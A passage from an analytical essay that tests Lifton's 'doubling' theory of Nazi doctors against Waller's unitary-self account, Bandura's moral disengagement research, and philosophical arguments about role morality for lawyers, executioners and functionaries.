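Eduard Wirths, the chief doctor, is the best case for the theory. Prisoners who observed him closely called him "kind", "conscientious" and "honest". Hermann Langbein, the political prisoner who worked as his secretary, believed he was the only Nazi doctor in Auschwitz who took no part in its corruption. Yet Lifton reports that Wirths set up the system of selections and supervised it for the two years in which most of the camp's murders took place. He also ran experiments in which surgeons removed most or all of a woman's cervix when a small tissue sample would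 have been enough, and many of the women suffered complications or died.

After the war Wirths surrendered to the British. According to a story that Lifton thinks is probably accurate, an officer shook his hand and told him he had now shaken hands with a man responsible for millions of deaths. Wirths hanged himself that night. Langbein told Lifton he believed Wirths did it because he had a conscience. But Wirths also faced trial and probable execution, and Lifton suggests that he may have wanted to stop being a burden to his family. The suicide is therefore only weak evidence that a moral self survived in him.

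Wirths also justified the selections by claiming that doctors would select more humanely than other SS men and would save more lives. Lifton says this claim sometimes had "a kernel of truth". A man who believed it could run the selections and help individual prisoners without having a second self or feeling that he had contradicted himself.

Lifton holds that every Nazi doctor in Auschwitz doubled, but in different ways. He describes Ernst B.'s doubling as limited, Mengele's as harmonious, and Wirths's as strong and full of conflict. This makes the theory hard to test. If a reluctant doctor, an enthusiastic one and a tormented one all count as evidence for it, it is unclear what kind of doctor would count against it.

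### One self that changed

In *Perpetrators of the Holocaust*, Waller (1996) accepts that a divided self may describe how perpetrators first adapt to their own atrocities, but he argues that it cannot explain people who keep committing them. He proposes a simpler "unitary-self" account, in which a person has only one self and the pressures of a situation or organisation fundamentally alter it.

To support Lifton, we would need evidence that a doctor kept his old moral outlook during the months of killing and returned to it whenever he left the camp. If Waller is right, the old outlook would fade, so after a year the doctor would think differently about the killing wherever he was.

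Private writing from the time would be the best evidence. Johann Kremer, a doctor who spent a few months at Auschwitz, kept a diary. After one of his first selections he wrote that Dante's inferno was "almost a comedy" by comparison. Lifton notes that the diary, already detached at that point, became more so in the following months. We would expect an earlier, more humane self to show in a private diary, but in Kremer's it seems to disappear. This supports Waller, although one short diary cannot settle the matter. The policemen of Battalion 101, who were horrified at Józefów but were volunteering to kill within months, are further evidence for his view.

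The story of a younger doctor at Auschwitz fits Waller's account too. He nearly collapsed at the first selection he saw, so his superiors put him under Mengele's guidance. Mengele taught him that selecting people was a way of "saving lives". His superiors also let his wife live at the camp, which was unusual, and assigned an elderly Jewish prisoner, a professor, to help with his medical thesis. The young man grew close to the professor. After several weeks he was able to do selections, and he continued until the end of the war. His wife's presence was meant to make the work easier, but it should have made it harder if he had depended on keeping an Auschwitz self apart from a husband's self.

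A more basic objection is that some doctors may have felt no moral conflict, and so had no need for a second self. More than 250 German doctors experimented on human beings during the war, and de Leeuw (2020), in *In the Name of Humanity*, finds no sign that they recognised any ethical limits on doing so. The objection fits these experimenters well, along with committed ideologues such as Fritz Klein, who compared killing Jews to removing a gangrenous appendix. It fits the young doctor who nearly collapsed less well, because he clearly did feel a conflict.

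### Guilt, home leave and the return to medicine

Both theories predict that a doctor would feel little guilt once he had settled into the camp. Lifton would say the Auschwitz self kept the guilt away, while Waller would say the man's standards had changed. Their predictions differ more for the period after the war. If the earlier self had survived with its ethics intact, we might expect it to be horrified once the doctor was safely home. Lifton found that none of the doctors he interviewed had really faced the morality of what he had done.

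His explanation is that the earlier self had to disown the Auschwitz self more or less permanently. That is possible, but it means the theory fits both guilt and its absence.

Some perpetrators did suffer at the time. A former army psychiatrist who had treated men from the Einsatzgruppen told Lifton that about 20% of those who did the shooting had severe anxiety, nightmares or similar symptoms. About half of these men seemed to have moral doubts, and the other half mainly found the work unpleasant. By his estimate, then, roughly one shooter in ten seemed morally distressed, but he was working from memory, and the figure covers only men whose distress was bad enough to notice.

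Behaviour on home leave looks like better evidence for doubling, but it could also fit Waller's account of a changed man. In an interview that Griffin quotes, Lifton says that the doctors went home for weekends or leave and behaved like ordinary fathers and husbands. A changed man could do the same if his view of Jews had changed but his view of his children had not. Knowing what the doctors thought about the killing while they were at home would be more informative. A restored earlier self should have felt at least some unease, whereas a changed man would have kept the outlook he had in the camp.

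Wirths's letters home are useful evidence because he wrote them at the time. In one he lists his purchases for the house, including a meat-pounder, a children's table and a hobbyhorse. Lifton points out that Wirths felt embarrassed about all the preparations, but not because of the victims. This counts a little against the idea that a morally intact Wirths was writing to his family. But he could hardly have expressed any horror in a letter the authorities might open, and Lifton thinks he sometimes wrote with such readers in mind.

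The doctors' return to civilian medicine seems to fit the image of two branches that merge again. Lifton describes men who took part directly in murder and later became conscientious, much-admired physicians. Kurt Heissmeyer infected twenty Jewish children with tuberculosis at the Neuengamme camp, and the children were later murdered at his request so that they could not testify. He went home to Magdeburg, where people thought highly of him as a lung specialist.

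However, the end of the regime would explain this just as well, as it does for other perpetrators who went home and kept out of trouble. If a situation can change a person who has only one self, a new situation may change that person again. The doctors' reputations are also doubtful evidence, because the German medical profession protected them. When the psychoanalyst Alexander Mitscherlich published a report on medical crimes, other doctors, by his account, bought up the whole printing so that nobody could read it. Some of Lifton's doctors also had not fully broken with their Nazi past. Ernst B. was nostalgic for the sense of purpose people had then, and several others tried to cover up their colleagues' crimes.

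### Why the doctors might describe themselves as divided

Lifton met these men more than thirty years after the war, when most of them wanted to appear as decent, conservative physicians. He recognised that they hoped a fellow doctor would confirm this. Many talked about their past as if they were observing somebody else's life. This may be a trace of doubling, but a man might also talk this way if he wanted to admit what happened without admitting that he was the kind of person who did it.

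The long delay is another difficulty. A doctor who distances himself in 1978 from what he did in 1943 is separating his present self from his past one, much as the former prisoners in Rwanda did when they insisted that they had become better people. Doubling is the claim that two selves existed side by side in 1943, and an account given 35 years later cannot show that.

Lifton sometimes infers a second self where mixed feelings would explain the behaviour. Höss recalled that SS men who regularly worked on selections poured out their hearts to him about how hard it was and then went back to work. Lifton interprets this as the earlier self complaining while the Auschwitz self carried on. But people often hate parts of their jobs and do them anyway, and nobody supposes that they have two selves. Lifton's 1982 article also lists nine other mechanisms, such as heavy drinking to numb feeling, blaming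 the victims and treating everything as a technical problem, which he places within doubling. These mechanisms may well explain most of the doctors' behaviour without doubling.

### Soldiers, cult members and terrorists

Lifton applied the idea widely. He suggested that doubling may be important in any criminal subculture, as when a Mafia boss orders a murder and remains a loving father and churchgoer. He also applied it to American chaplains and psychiatrists in Vietnam, who helped distressed soldiers get back to combat and, he argued, had formed a "military self" to do so. He thought even prisoners at Auschwitz had to double to survive. Used this broadly, the term covers nearly everyone who adjusts to an extreme setting, whether they kill, save lives or just try to stay alive, so it cannot explain why some of them became killers.

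He later studied Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995. He thought its members had an "Aum self" that thrived in the group and another self that had doubts about it. Those doubts could be evidence that an older outlook had survived alongside the new one, but they could also be the ordinary doubts of someone with a single self who was unsure about the cult.

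Griffin, a historian of fascism, builds on this work to explain terrorists. He objects to Lifton's description of doubling as "socialization to evil", because terrorists believe they are serving a sacred cause. In what he calls "heroic doubling", a person who feels lost or humiliated develops a warrior self that can kill without fear or guilt, while the original personality remains intact and normal. He draws on Greek heroes, comic books and films such as *Fight Club*, as well as real cases.

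Griffin acknowledges that nobody has tested his model, and no published study seems to have tested Lifton's original theory against Waller's either. Griffin's real-life examples include Ted Kaczynski, Timothy McVeigh and Anders Breivik, whose biographies, he writes, show a "slow metamorphosis" from normal person to sacred warrior. That sounds much more like Waller's account of one self changing over time than like a second self existing alongside an intact original.

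## How can a working conscience stay silent about some acts?

According to Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, a perpetrator who is kind at home may do serious harm without a second self or a changed one, because he fails to apply his ordinary standards to some of what he does. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how this could happen. People learn standards of right and wrong as they grow up. Self-sanctions usually restrain them before they act, because they expect to feel guilty if they act cruelly and to respect themselves if they behave well. But self-sanctions work only when something activates them. Roughly, a person has to see that an act is wrong, that it does harm and that he is responsible for it. If he can avoid one of these conclusions, he can act without guilt and without giving up any of his standards.

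Bandura gives the example of military training, which he argues turns civilians into fighters without changing their personalities or moral standards. It teaches them to see killing in war as a different kind of act, so a soldier could kill an enemy and still be horrified by a murder in his home town.

### Eight ways to avoid self-reproach

Bandura lists eight mechanisms of moral disengagement and groups them by whether the person reinterprets the act, their responsibility for it, its consequences or the victim. One of his examples is Terpil, an American arms dealer who left the CIA in disgrace and sold weapons and assassination equipment to dictators.

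Three mechanisms change how a person sees the act. In moral justification, the person presents the harm as serving a good purpose. Terpil, for example, claimed that he had helped British and American covert operations. In euphemistic labelling, the person gives the harm a harmless name. Terpil called his business Intercontinental Technology and said it met "consumer needs". In advantageous comparison, the person compares the act with something as bad or worse. When an interviewer asked about the torture equipment he had supplied to Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, Terpil replied that the people who sold napalm at Dow Chemical probably felt no more responsible than he did. Bandura thinks these three together are the most powerful set of mechanisms, because they can make a person proud of the harm as well as free of guilt.

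Two more mechanisms concern responsibility. A person can displace it onto somebody else, usually a superior who gave the order. Terpil had no superior, but he could leave responsibility with his customers, since he regarded himself as "neutral, and commercial". Diffusion spreads responsibility over many people. Terpil depended on manufacturers, warehouse operators, shippers and people who obtained export licences, each of whom did a small job that looked respectable.

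A person can also ignore, minimize or disbelieve the consequences. Terpil said he never wanted to know what his customers did with the weapons. "You have to blank it off," he said, adding that he would not have been in the business if he had thought about it all the time.

The last two mechanisms concern the victims. A perpetrator can dehumanize them, as Greek torturers did when they called their prisoners "worms", or blame them for what happens to them. Bandura quotes no statement from Terpil that clearly does either, such as one calling Amin's prisoners vermin or insisting that anyone who opposed Amin was asking for trouble.

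Terpil illustrates the excuses well, but he is weaker evidence for the theory. He jumped bail after selling assassination equipment to an undercover FBI agent, and a man with no scruples could have given an interviewer the same excuses. The theory more plausibly describes the respectable people in his supply chain, who may have had consciences to quiet.

Company records have a similar limitation. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) examined internal documents and public statements from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis-producing industries and found that each industry used all but one of the mechanisms. This shows that the excuses were available to employees, but not that anyone needed them in order to go to work.

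### Why the theory predicts decency elsewhere

An excuse usually covers only some acts. If an executioner tells himself that the jury made the decision, he cannot use that excuse for lying to his wife or stealing from a colleague. His standards are intact, so he should still feel guilty about wrongs like these.

The theory can also explain why some perpetrators are so conscientious. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, distinguishes feeling a duty to one's superiors from feeling accountable for the effects of one's work. Someone who felt neither would be unreliable whenever the boss was away. The most effective functionary feels a strong duty to his superiors but no responsibility for the harm, so his diligence is not a sign that he has doubts.

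If an excuse stops working, guilt should return, as it may have done for the policeman at Józefów whose second victim turned out to be German. Bandura's own example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who came upon the massacre of about 500 Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Thompson saw a terrified woman with a baby in her arms and another child clinging to her leg. He put his helicopter in the line of fire, told his gunner to shoot at approaching American soldiers if they tried to harm the villagers, and got about a dozen people out. He then rescued a two-year-old boy from a ditch full of bodies. "I had a son at home about the same age," he explained. His case shows that a man can bring his feelings as a father into a war, which a disengaged soldier would have to avoid. It doesn't show that a silenced conscience recovers, because Thompson was never one of the killers.

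Bandura holds that disengagement is gradual. People begin with milder acts that cause them some discomfort, and the discomfort fades with repetition. A guard at San Quentin prison in California strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions. He said it never bothered him while he was doing it, but he would think about it after he got home. Eventually it became "just another job". His conscience seems to have troubled him only at home at first, and later not at all. By that stage, Bandura's theory is hard to distinguish from Waller's unitary-self account. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the guard had become more tolerant of killing in general or only of executions.

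### Schoolchildren near Rome

Bandura also tried to measure how readily people accept such excuses. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) asked 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 in a community near Rome how much they agreed with 32 statements, four for each mechanism, such as "Teasing someone does not really hurt them." The researchers also asked the pupils' mothers, teachers and classmates how the pupils behaved.

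Pupils who accepted more of the excuses anticipated less guilt and reported more delinquency, which included theft, cheating and truancy. Among the 675 older pupils, the correlation between accepting excuses and delinquency was 0.45 when pupils reported their own delinquency and 0.27 when their mothers reported it. The 0.45 is probably too high, because pupils who admit to bad attitudes may also be franker about bad behaviour, and the 0.27 may be too low, because mothers don't know about everything their children do.

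Excuses about the act and the victim were more closely linked to delinquency (correlations of 0.42 and 0.39) than excuses about responsibility or consequences (0.19 and 0.21). Many perpetrators of atrocities say that they were following orders, but schoolchildren rarely misbehave on orders, so the pattern may not carry over to armies and companies.

A more serious problem is that the questionnaire cannot show whether a pupil's standards are intact. One statement is "It is alright to beat someone who bad mouths your family." A boy who agrees may believe that violence is wrong and be making a convenient exception. Or he may have grown up with a code of honour that requires the beating, so he has no contrary standard to disengage. Both boys get the same score, although only the first fits Bandura's theory. The statement that it is not a bad thing to "get high" once in a while has the same problem,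 because plenty of people simply believe it.

### Prison staff who carry out executions

Executions are a closer match to the adult cases, because prison staff kill deliberately and repeatedly as part of their job. People disagree about whether this is wrong, so an executioner does not automatically count as a perpetrator. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comfort the victims' families and the condemned prisoner, and guards who play no part in executions. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* reports that the researchers interviewed nearly 250 people. Staff also rated their agreement with 19 statements. La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas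 moralmente reprochables* quotes one of them, that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes.

The execution teams scored highest on justifying the death penalty, denying personal responsibility and dehumanizing the prisoners. The uninvolved guards rejected these views. The support teams were closer to the execution but rejected them more firmly, so the Death Penalty Information Center's summary that disengagement rises with closeness to the execution is too simple.

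In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how the execution procedure divides responsibility. One team member straps down the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms, torso and head. "It's not up to me to say yea or nay," one guard said of the decision to execute. Another said his life was "like a switch" that he turned on when he arrived at work and off when he left. La Nación reports that staff never discuss this part of their work, even with their families or one another.

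The difference between the groups has a simpler explanation than compartmentalization, although these remarks sound a lot like it. People who believe in the death penalty are presumably more willing to join an execution team, and they would agree with the statements whether or not they needed to quiet their conscience. One executioner said he would stop if he felt the work was against his morals and the Bible. If he meant it, he was applying his standards to the work and finding it acceptable.

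Another executioner's account is better evidence for Bandura. The first execution upset him but the next two or three did not, and the change troubled him: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He seems to have expected his conscience to react, which suggests that he still held the standard.

Bandura also reports that support staff moved towards disengagement as they took part in more executions. He attributes this to hearing victims' families describe the murders in detail. He may be right, but these accounts could also have sincerely changed their minds about the death penalty. Staff who could not accept the work may also have left, so the experienced staff were those who had always found it tolerable.

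Bandura presents executioners as caring and compassionate in the rest of their lives, as the theory predicts, but the three groups were compared on their attitudes to executions. To test the prediction, someone would have to find out how they treated their families, neighbours and the other prisoners.

### Does the excuse come before the act?

Moral disengagement must come before a harmful act to cause it, but people can also use any of its eight mechanisms afterwards to feel better about what they have done.

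The best evidence that people can quiet their conscience before they do harm is experimental. In a 1975 study, Bandura and two colleagues had volunteers punish other people's poor performance with electric shocks. Nobody received the shocks, but the volunteers didn't know that. Some volunteers set the shocks individually and others as a group, and they heard the people they were punishing described in humane, neutral or animal-like terms. Volunteers punished more harshly when they shared responsibility or heard the dehumanizing description, and most harshly when both applied. In other experiments, people behaved more cruelly after researchers gave aggression a harmless-sounding name.

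The researchers set up these conditions before anyone pressed a button, so the conditions must have caused the difference. It is less certain that the conditions worked by quieting the volunteers' consciences. Bandura and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that earlier experiments had assumed this step without measuring it. People in a group might also be harsher because they encourage each other.

The 1996 study also could not show whether the excuses came before the behaviour, because it measured both at about the same time. Bandura and colleagues showed that their causal model fitted the data better than two alternatives in which an aggressive temperament came first, but in neither alternative did misconduct lead to the excuses.

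Longitudinal studies have not always supported Bandura's theory. In *Disengaging from Evil*, which followed adolescents over time, boys who had behaved more antisocially at the first measurement were more morally disengaged at the second. In the models that controlled for psychopathy or narcissism, earlier disengagement did not significantly predict later antisocial behaviour in either sex. For boys, at least, this looks more like making excuses afterwards. However, a questionnaire would easily miss an excuse that a boy thinks of a minute before a fight. The same doubt has come up in research on sport, where *Moral Disengagement in Youth Athletes* describes a proposal that disengagement could just as plausibly result from antisocial play as cause it, and that each may reinforce the other.

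Guilt offers another test of the theory, since disengagement is supposed to prevent it. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, combined studies of moral disengagement at work. More disengaged employees committed more misconduct. Weaker awareness that a moral question was at stake, more lenient judgments and less anticipated guilt accounted for part of this link, as Bandura would expect. But more disengaged employees also felt more guilt and shame after misconduct.

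This could mean that an excuse is more convincing before the harm than after it. Guilty people may also look harder for excuses, in which case the guilt would come first, or disengaged employees may have done more to feel guilty about. All three explanations are problems for the claim that disengagement reliably prevents guilt. A perpetrator who says years later that he was tormented could therefore have been disengaged when he acted.

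An excuse can come before a wrong or after it, and both can happen in the same person. A man may need only a small excuse to commit a small wrong. Once he has committed it, he has a reason to believe the excuse, which makes a larger wrong easier. This fits Bandura's description of gradual disengagement and the way the policemen of Battalion 101 got used to killing. It also means that the excuses perpetrators give at trial are a poor guide to what they were thinking when they began.

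People can also do wrong at work without much moral disengagement. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* covers 410 studies, with 140,808 people, of wrongdoing meant to benefit the employer. Moral disengagement helped to explain this behaviour among employees whose organisation put them under stress, but among those attracted to their organisation, the explanation was that they identified with it. Loyal employees may think they are doing the right thing and so have less need of an excuse.

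### A passing state or a character trait?

Bandura's theory describes a process by which an otherwise decent person reasons his way past a particular wrong, which could explain how a good neighbour does terrible things at work. Much of the research instead measures a trait, the general tendency to accept excuses, which would tend to make him a worse neighbour as well.

Late in his career, Bandura argued that moral disengagement is not a character trait and that some researchers were measuring it wrongly. He was partly responsible for the confusion, since the 1996 study scored pupils on their "proneness" to disengage and called high scorers "high moral disengagers".

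As a trait, moral disengagement is linked to more than harmful acts. The older pupils near Rome who accepted more excuses were also less helpful and kind, although the correlations were weak (−0.18 when teachers rated helpfulness and −0.17 when classmates did). Under the bell-curve model used earlier for mass killers, correlations of this size would leave about 35% of the most excuse-prone 5% of pupils more helpful than the typical pupil. The true share is probably lower, because imperfect ratings make the correlations look weaker than they are. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that more morally disengaged employees did less to help beyond their formal duties, performed their own tasks worse, and tended to score higher on narcissism and psychopathy.

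But the tendency is not completely fixed. In *A short-term longitudinal study on the development of moral disengagement among schoolchildren*, Bjärehed, Sjögren and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,373 Swedish pupils in fifth grade and again in sixth. The quality of a pupil's relationship with the teacher helped to predict the pupil's disengagement a year later, even after accounting for initial disengagement. If a teacher can influence disengagement, a military unit or a sales department probably can too.

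Some business ethics researchers want to use the term "moral disengagement" only for the process. They define it as reasoning that shifts a person's judgment from "this act is wrong" towards either "this act is not wrong" or "the person who did it is not responsible". Their definition is not limited to Bandura's eight mechanisms, so it can include others, such as the thought that anything legal is acceptable. They treat euphemisms as a sign that someone is disengaging, not as a separate mechanism.

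This definition is clearer than Bandura's list, and it would stop researchers from drawing conclusions about a process from a trait questionnaire. But it also requires the reasoning to be selective, applying only to a particular act or type of act, so it can't be used as evidence that perpetrators are decent elsewhere. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people about unrelated wrongs. An executioner who accepts every excuse for executions but none for cheating on his taxes would support Bandura's theory, while one who accepts excuses for both would look more like the excuse-prone pupils near Rome.

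## Can a job permit what would be wrong outside it?

Some of what perpetrators tell themselves may be true, although Bandura treats it as excuses. When a member of an execution team says that the decision was not up to him, he may be avoiding responsibility, or he may be right about who was responsible. If role morality is right that a particular job changes what its holder may do, a person who does that job and is kind at home is not compartmentalizing, because he does nothing wrong in either place.

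Philosophers have mostly argued about this using the example of lawyers. Suppose a man admits to his lawyer that he robbed a shop. A customer saw him do it and identifies him in court. She had been drinking that evening and wasn't wearing her glasses, and the lawyer uses both facts to persuade the jury that she may be mistaken, although he knows she isn't. Many lawyers would say he was doing his duty, but most people would think badly of him if he did the same thing to her outside court to protect a guilty friend.

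### The case for the lawyer

In a 1976 article, *The Lawyer as Friend*, the Harvard law professor Charles Fried defended lawyers who fight hard for unsavoury clients. He compared the lawyer to a "special purpose friend", as Kennedy (2025) recalls in a tribute to him. "Justice is not all," Fried wrote, and we may keep some of our concern for the people we choose. Nobody blames a woman for spending her Saturday helping a friend move house when strangers need help more. Fried argued that a lawyer may devote himself to a client in a similar way.

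This is a good defence of taking the robber's case but a weaker one of what the lawyer does to the witness. Friendship allows us to favour a friend with our time and effort, but it does not normally allow us to harm others for the friend's sake.

The other main defence appeals to the legal system as a whole. In an answer on AskPhilosophers, Thomas Pogge compares it to football. Spectators get the most exciting match when the players try to win, not when they try to make the match exciting. In theory, courts likewise reach the fairest outcomes when each lawyer tries to win. Some tactics are still forbidden, such as bribing the referee or poisoning opponents. The opposing side should at least have its own lawyer, so Pogge sees a harder problem when a lawyer's tactics hurt an innocent third party. The witness to the robbery is in that position, because the prosecutor will defend her credibility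 only as far as it helps the prosecution, and nobody in the courtroom represents her.

### From the institution to the act

The argument from the legal system has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The adversarial system is morally justified.
2. The system needs defence lawyers.
3. Defence lawyers cannot do their job without sometimes discrediting truthful witnesses.
4. So a defence lawyer may discredit a truthful witness.

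Few people would deny that the system needs defence lawyers, but critics have questioned every other step.

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom doubted that the lawyer's role is as securely justified as some others. He accepted that many roles change which considerations count. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give two of his examples: parents may put their own children ahead of needier ones, and scientists try to extend knowledge without considering how people will use it. Lee's *Roles and Moral Irrelevance* quotes a passage in which he distinguishes the lawyer's role by its "required indifference" to many consequences that would plainly matter elsewhere. Doctors also ignore a good deal about their patients, but in an extract titled *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, Wasserstrom argues that trying to cure disease is good in itself, whereas trying to win every lawsuit is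 not. A doctor who treats a robber has done something good whatever the hospital is like, while a lawyer who gets the robber acquitted has to appeal to the merits of the legal system to justify doing so.

The legal philosopher David Luban accepts that lawyers can follow a morality of their own, but only if their role is morally justified. He argues that lawyers use the "adversary system excuse" to justify far too much. The excuse is most convincing in criminal cases, where the state has police, prosecutors and prisons and the defendant may have only a lawyer. It is much less convincing when a large company's lawyers wear down an injured customer who cannot afford to continue the case.

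How much good the system is supposed to do also matters. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) distinguishes three claims made for adversarial institutions. The strongest is that everyone pursuing narrow aims works better than everyone trying to take everything into account. A more modest claim is that if some people are partisan, it is best that all are. The weakest is that the institution can neutralise the damage partisans do, but this gives nobody a reason to be partisan, just as a good hospital limits the harm reckless drivers cause without giving anyone permission to drive recklessly.

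If defense lawyers tested the rest of the prosecution's evidence but spared any witness they knew to be right, jurors would soon learn to treat a gentle cross-examination as a sign of guilt, and clients would stop telling their lawyers the truth. This is a strong reason to let lawyers challenge how well any witness could see. It does not justify humiliating a witness with questions about her divorce, because the system can work without them.

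Applbaum's main objection is that the conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true, since an institution may be right to allow something that its members would be wrong to do. A society may benefit from having many conflicting opinions in circulation, but this does not entitle anyone to spread information they believe to be false. Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, whose people cheat and harm one another whenever they benefit from it. In neighbouring Roland, everyone appoints a trustee to do the same things for them. The people of Roland suffer the same harms, but they take pride in their professional virtue. The trustees' promises to their clients cannot justify these harms, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force.

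Roland is a convincing counterexample to the idea that serving a client is enough justification. It is a weaker objection to courts, because Applbaum does not suppose that Roland's arrangements produce anything better than Badland's, whereas defenders of the adversarial system think it produces justice.

How much weight that good should carry depends on whether morality is a matter of adding up benefits and burdens. Applbaum concedes that if it is, there is no deep objection to a profession whose benefits at least equal its burdens. He favours a different view, heavily influenced by Kant, that we owe each person we harm a reason she could reasonably accept. The lawyer can tell the witness that she might one day be falsely accused herself, and would then want a lawyer to test everyone who testified against her. A reasonable person could accept this as a reason for questions about her glasses.

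Applbaum thinks the most promising argument for such permissions is fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should carry their share of its burdens. Rival candidates or companies might therefore lose their right to complain about some hard tactics. But the conditions are strict, and a witness ordered to appear in court does not meet them, because the witness has not joined willingly.

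### The executioner of Paris

Lawyers also argue, more simply, that discrediting the witness is not deception at all. In *Are Lawyers Liars?*, Applbaum (2009) recalls that lawyers were indignant when he suggested they were "serial liars", and replied that he had misdescribed the practice of law. If a profession creates new kinds of action that can be judged only by its own rules, there is no ordinary wrong for the role to excuse.

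Some acts exist only within a practice. Nobody can castle outside chess, so it makes no sense to ask whether castling would be wrong elsewhere. But people can create false beliefs outside court and kill without legal authority. Applbaum argues that when a profession gives an act a new description, the old one remains true.

He had made the remark about liars at the end of *Professional Detachment* (1995), an article on Charles-Henri Sanson, whose profession makes the problem much starker. Sanson was chief executioner to Louis XVI and then to the republic that replaced him. He ran the guillotine in Paris in the 1790s, according to The Paris Review. He beheaded the king who had appointed him, then served one revolutionary faction after another, often executing the people who had previously given him orders.

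Applbaum constructs an argument between Sanson and a critic, the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26*, the notes for a philosophy of law course, outlines it. Mercier accuses Sanson of killing for money. Sanson answers that soldiers and doctors take money too, and that an executioner who let his own opinions decide which sentences to carry out would replace the rule of law with arbitrariness. Mercier points out that the law may require executions but does not require anyone in particular to become an executioner. Sanson finds this incoherent, because he acts in the public's name, and if he is to blame then so is everyone who approves of capital punishment. Mercier is willing to conclude that capital punishment is wrong, because it turns men into killers.

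Mercier objects that Sanson will kill for any master. Sanson replies that he serves public order, which depends on the state's monopoly on violence, and that he would resign if carrying out the state's orders no longer led to stability. He says that many angry citizens would have killed Robespierre, but only Sanson could execute him. He even defends executing innocent people, as long as an authorised court has condemned them.

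Sanson has a point about Robespierre. An execution is always a killing, but a killing after a fair trial differs morally from a lynching, even if the physical act is the same. The difference comes from the trial, in which someone weighs the evidence and the accused can answer it, not from the word "execution". At the height of the Terror, the courts had abandoned much of this, while Sanson's title and technique stayed the same. People could therefore tell less and less about whether a killing was justified from hearing it called an execution.

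Sanson's most interesting argument is that if he refused to carry out the sentences he thought unjust, he would be killing only people he personally condemned, which would make him a hired assassin. Mercier replies that he is asking Sanson only to refuse some of the executions the law orders, not to kill anyone it has spared. Mercier seems right, because an executioner who refuses does not impose a sentence of his own, and the state can still review the case while the prisoner is alive.

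Applbaum distinguishes Sanson from Eichmann, the official who hid behind orders, because Sanson knew what he was doing and had to answer for it in public. Sanson also claimed to judge his role as a whole, though he would not judge each execution. But he stayed in the role through the whole series of governments, and a promise to resign means little if it is hard to imagine what would have made him do it.

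### The railwayman who did not ask

Sanson could see the people he killed, but many roles keep their holders from learning what their work does. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) imagines a railwayman called J, whose upbringing taught him that a good person carries out his assigned duties and does not meddle in other people's. Early in his career, J was mildly curious about what his trains carried. His superiors told him firmly to attend to his own job, and he stopped asking. Later the trains carried munitions, and Jews on their way to extermination camps. When questioned afterwards, J says sincerely that he did not know, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he did his duty.

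MacIntyre thinks ignoring facts is sometimes acceptable. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if the winner is arrogant and the prize will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office should not return a handgun to an owner he knows is dangerously paranoid, regardless of the office's rules. J treated his own case like the examiner's and never asked whether it was more like the clerk's.

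Would it have been fair to expect him to ask? According to MacIntyre, people can question the standards of their roles only if they see themselves as more than those roles and have family, friends or colleagues with whom they can test their judgments. He worries that the separate spheres of modern life make both difficult. A company's scientists may have to keep quiet when their chief executive exaggerates their progress to support the share price, but they would face expulsion from their profession if they falsified data in a journal. They can move between the two standards without noticing.

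Alasdair MacIntyre's best evidence comes from a study of the American electric power industry in the 1970s, in which he played a minor part. Executives tended to answer substantially the same questions differently depending on whether they were speaking as executives, as parents or as citizens. They could seriously consider reducing overall power consumption when they spoke as consumers or citizens, but not when they spoke as executives. Giving different answers is not necessarily a fault, because an executive has obligations to a company that a parent does not. It is more worrying that they seemed unaware that their answers changed.

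People who live like this lack what MacIntyre calls integrity, which means having the same moral character in different settings, and constancy, which means pursuing the same goods over long periods. They cannot judge a role by anything outside it, so they have lost part of their moral agency. MacIntyre thinks this loss does not reduce their responsibility, because staying divided takes effort. Practical questions, such as whether to go on doing the job in this way, keep leading beyond the role, and a person has to train himself to stop thinking at that point. He therefore helps create his own division. J is even more responsible, since he could judge his way of life as a whole and proudly declared it the best. On MacIntyre's view, J is guilty even if he really did not know.

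This argument is most persuasive when a person shows signs of having suppressed a question. J was curious early on and had begun to ask, but he stopped when his superiors told him to. It is harder to say what a person refused if nobody around him ever raised a doubt and none occurred to him. MacIntyre may also exaggerate how common this condition is. Sinnicks, who is sympathetic to much of his work, argues that he overstates how far people accept the prevailing definitions of success. The account manager who called her client's loans "hardly moral" carried on with her work even though she could judge it from outside.

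### Why judges should ignore some things

A judge ought to ignore a defendant's religion, and a benefits officer ought to pay a rude claimant as promptly as a polite one. In private, both may choose their friends by religion or manners. The narrower standard they apply at work protects everyone who has to deal with them. It would be consistent for a judge to show the same sympathies in court as at home, but it would be bad.

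Some legal theorists defend the lawyer's role on similar grounds. Simon (2015) discusses several of them, including Bradley Wendel, Tim Dare and Daniel Markovits, who start from the fact that people disagree deeply about morality. According to Simon, they differ from writers such as Luban in thinking that concerns about justice must give way to the needs of social order. *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation* argues that law exists to settle moral disagreements by a procedure, at least provisionally, and that it could not do so if the people who carry it out went back to acting on their own moral views.

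This argument is stronger for judges than for executioners. A judge who refuses to enforce a contract because she dislikes the law has not merely stayed out of the matter. She has decided it in favour of the other party, who may be no more deserving. (She can step aside and let a colleague hear the case, which is closer to what Mercier asked of Sanson.)

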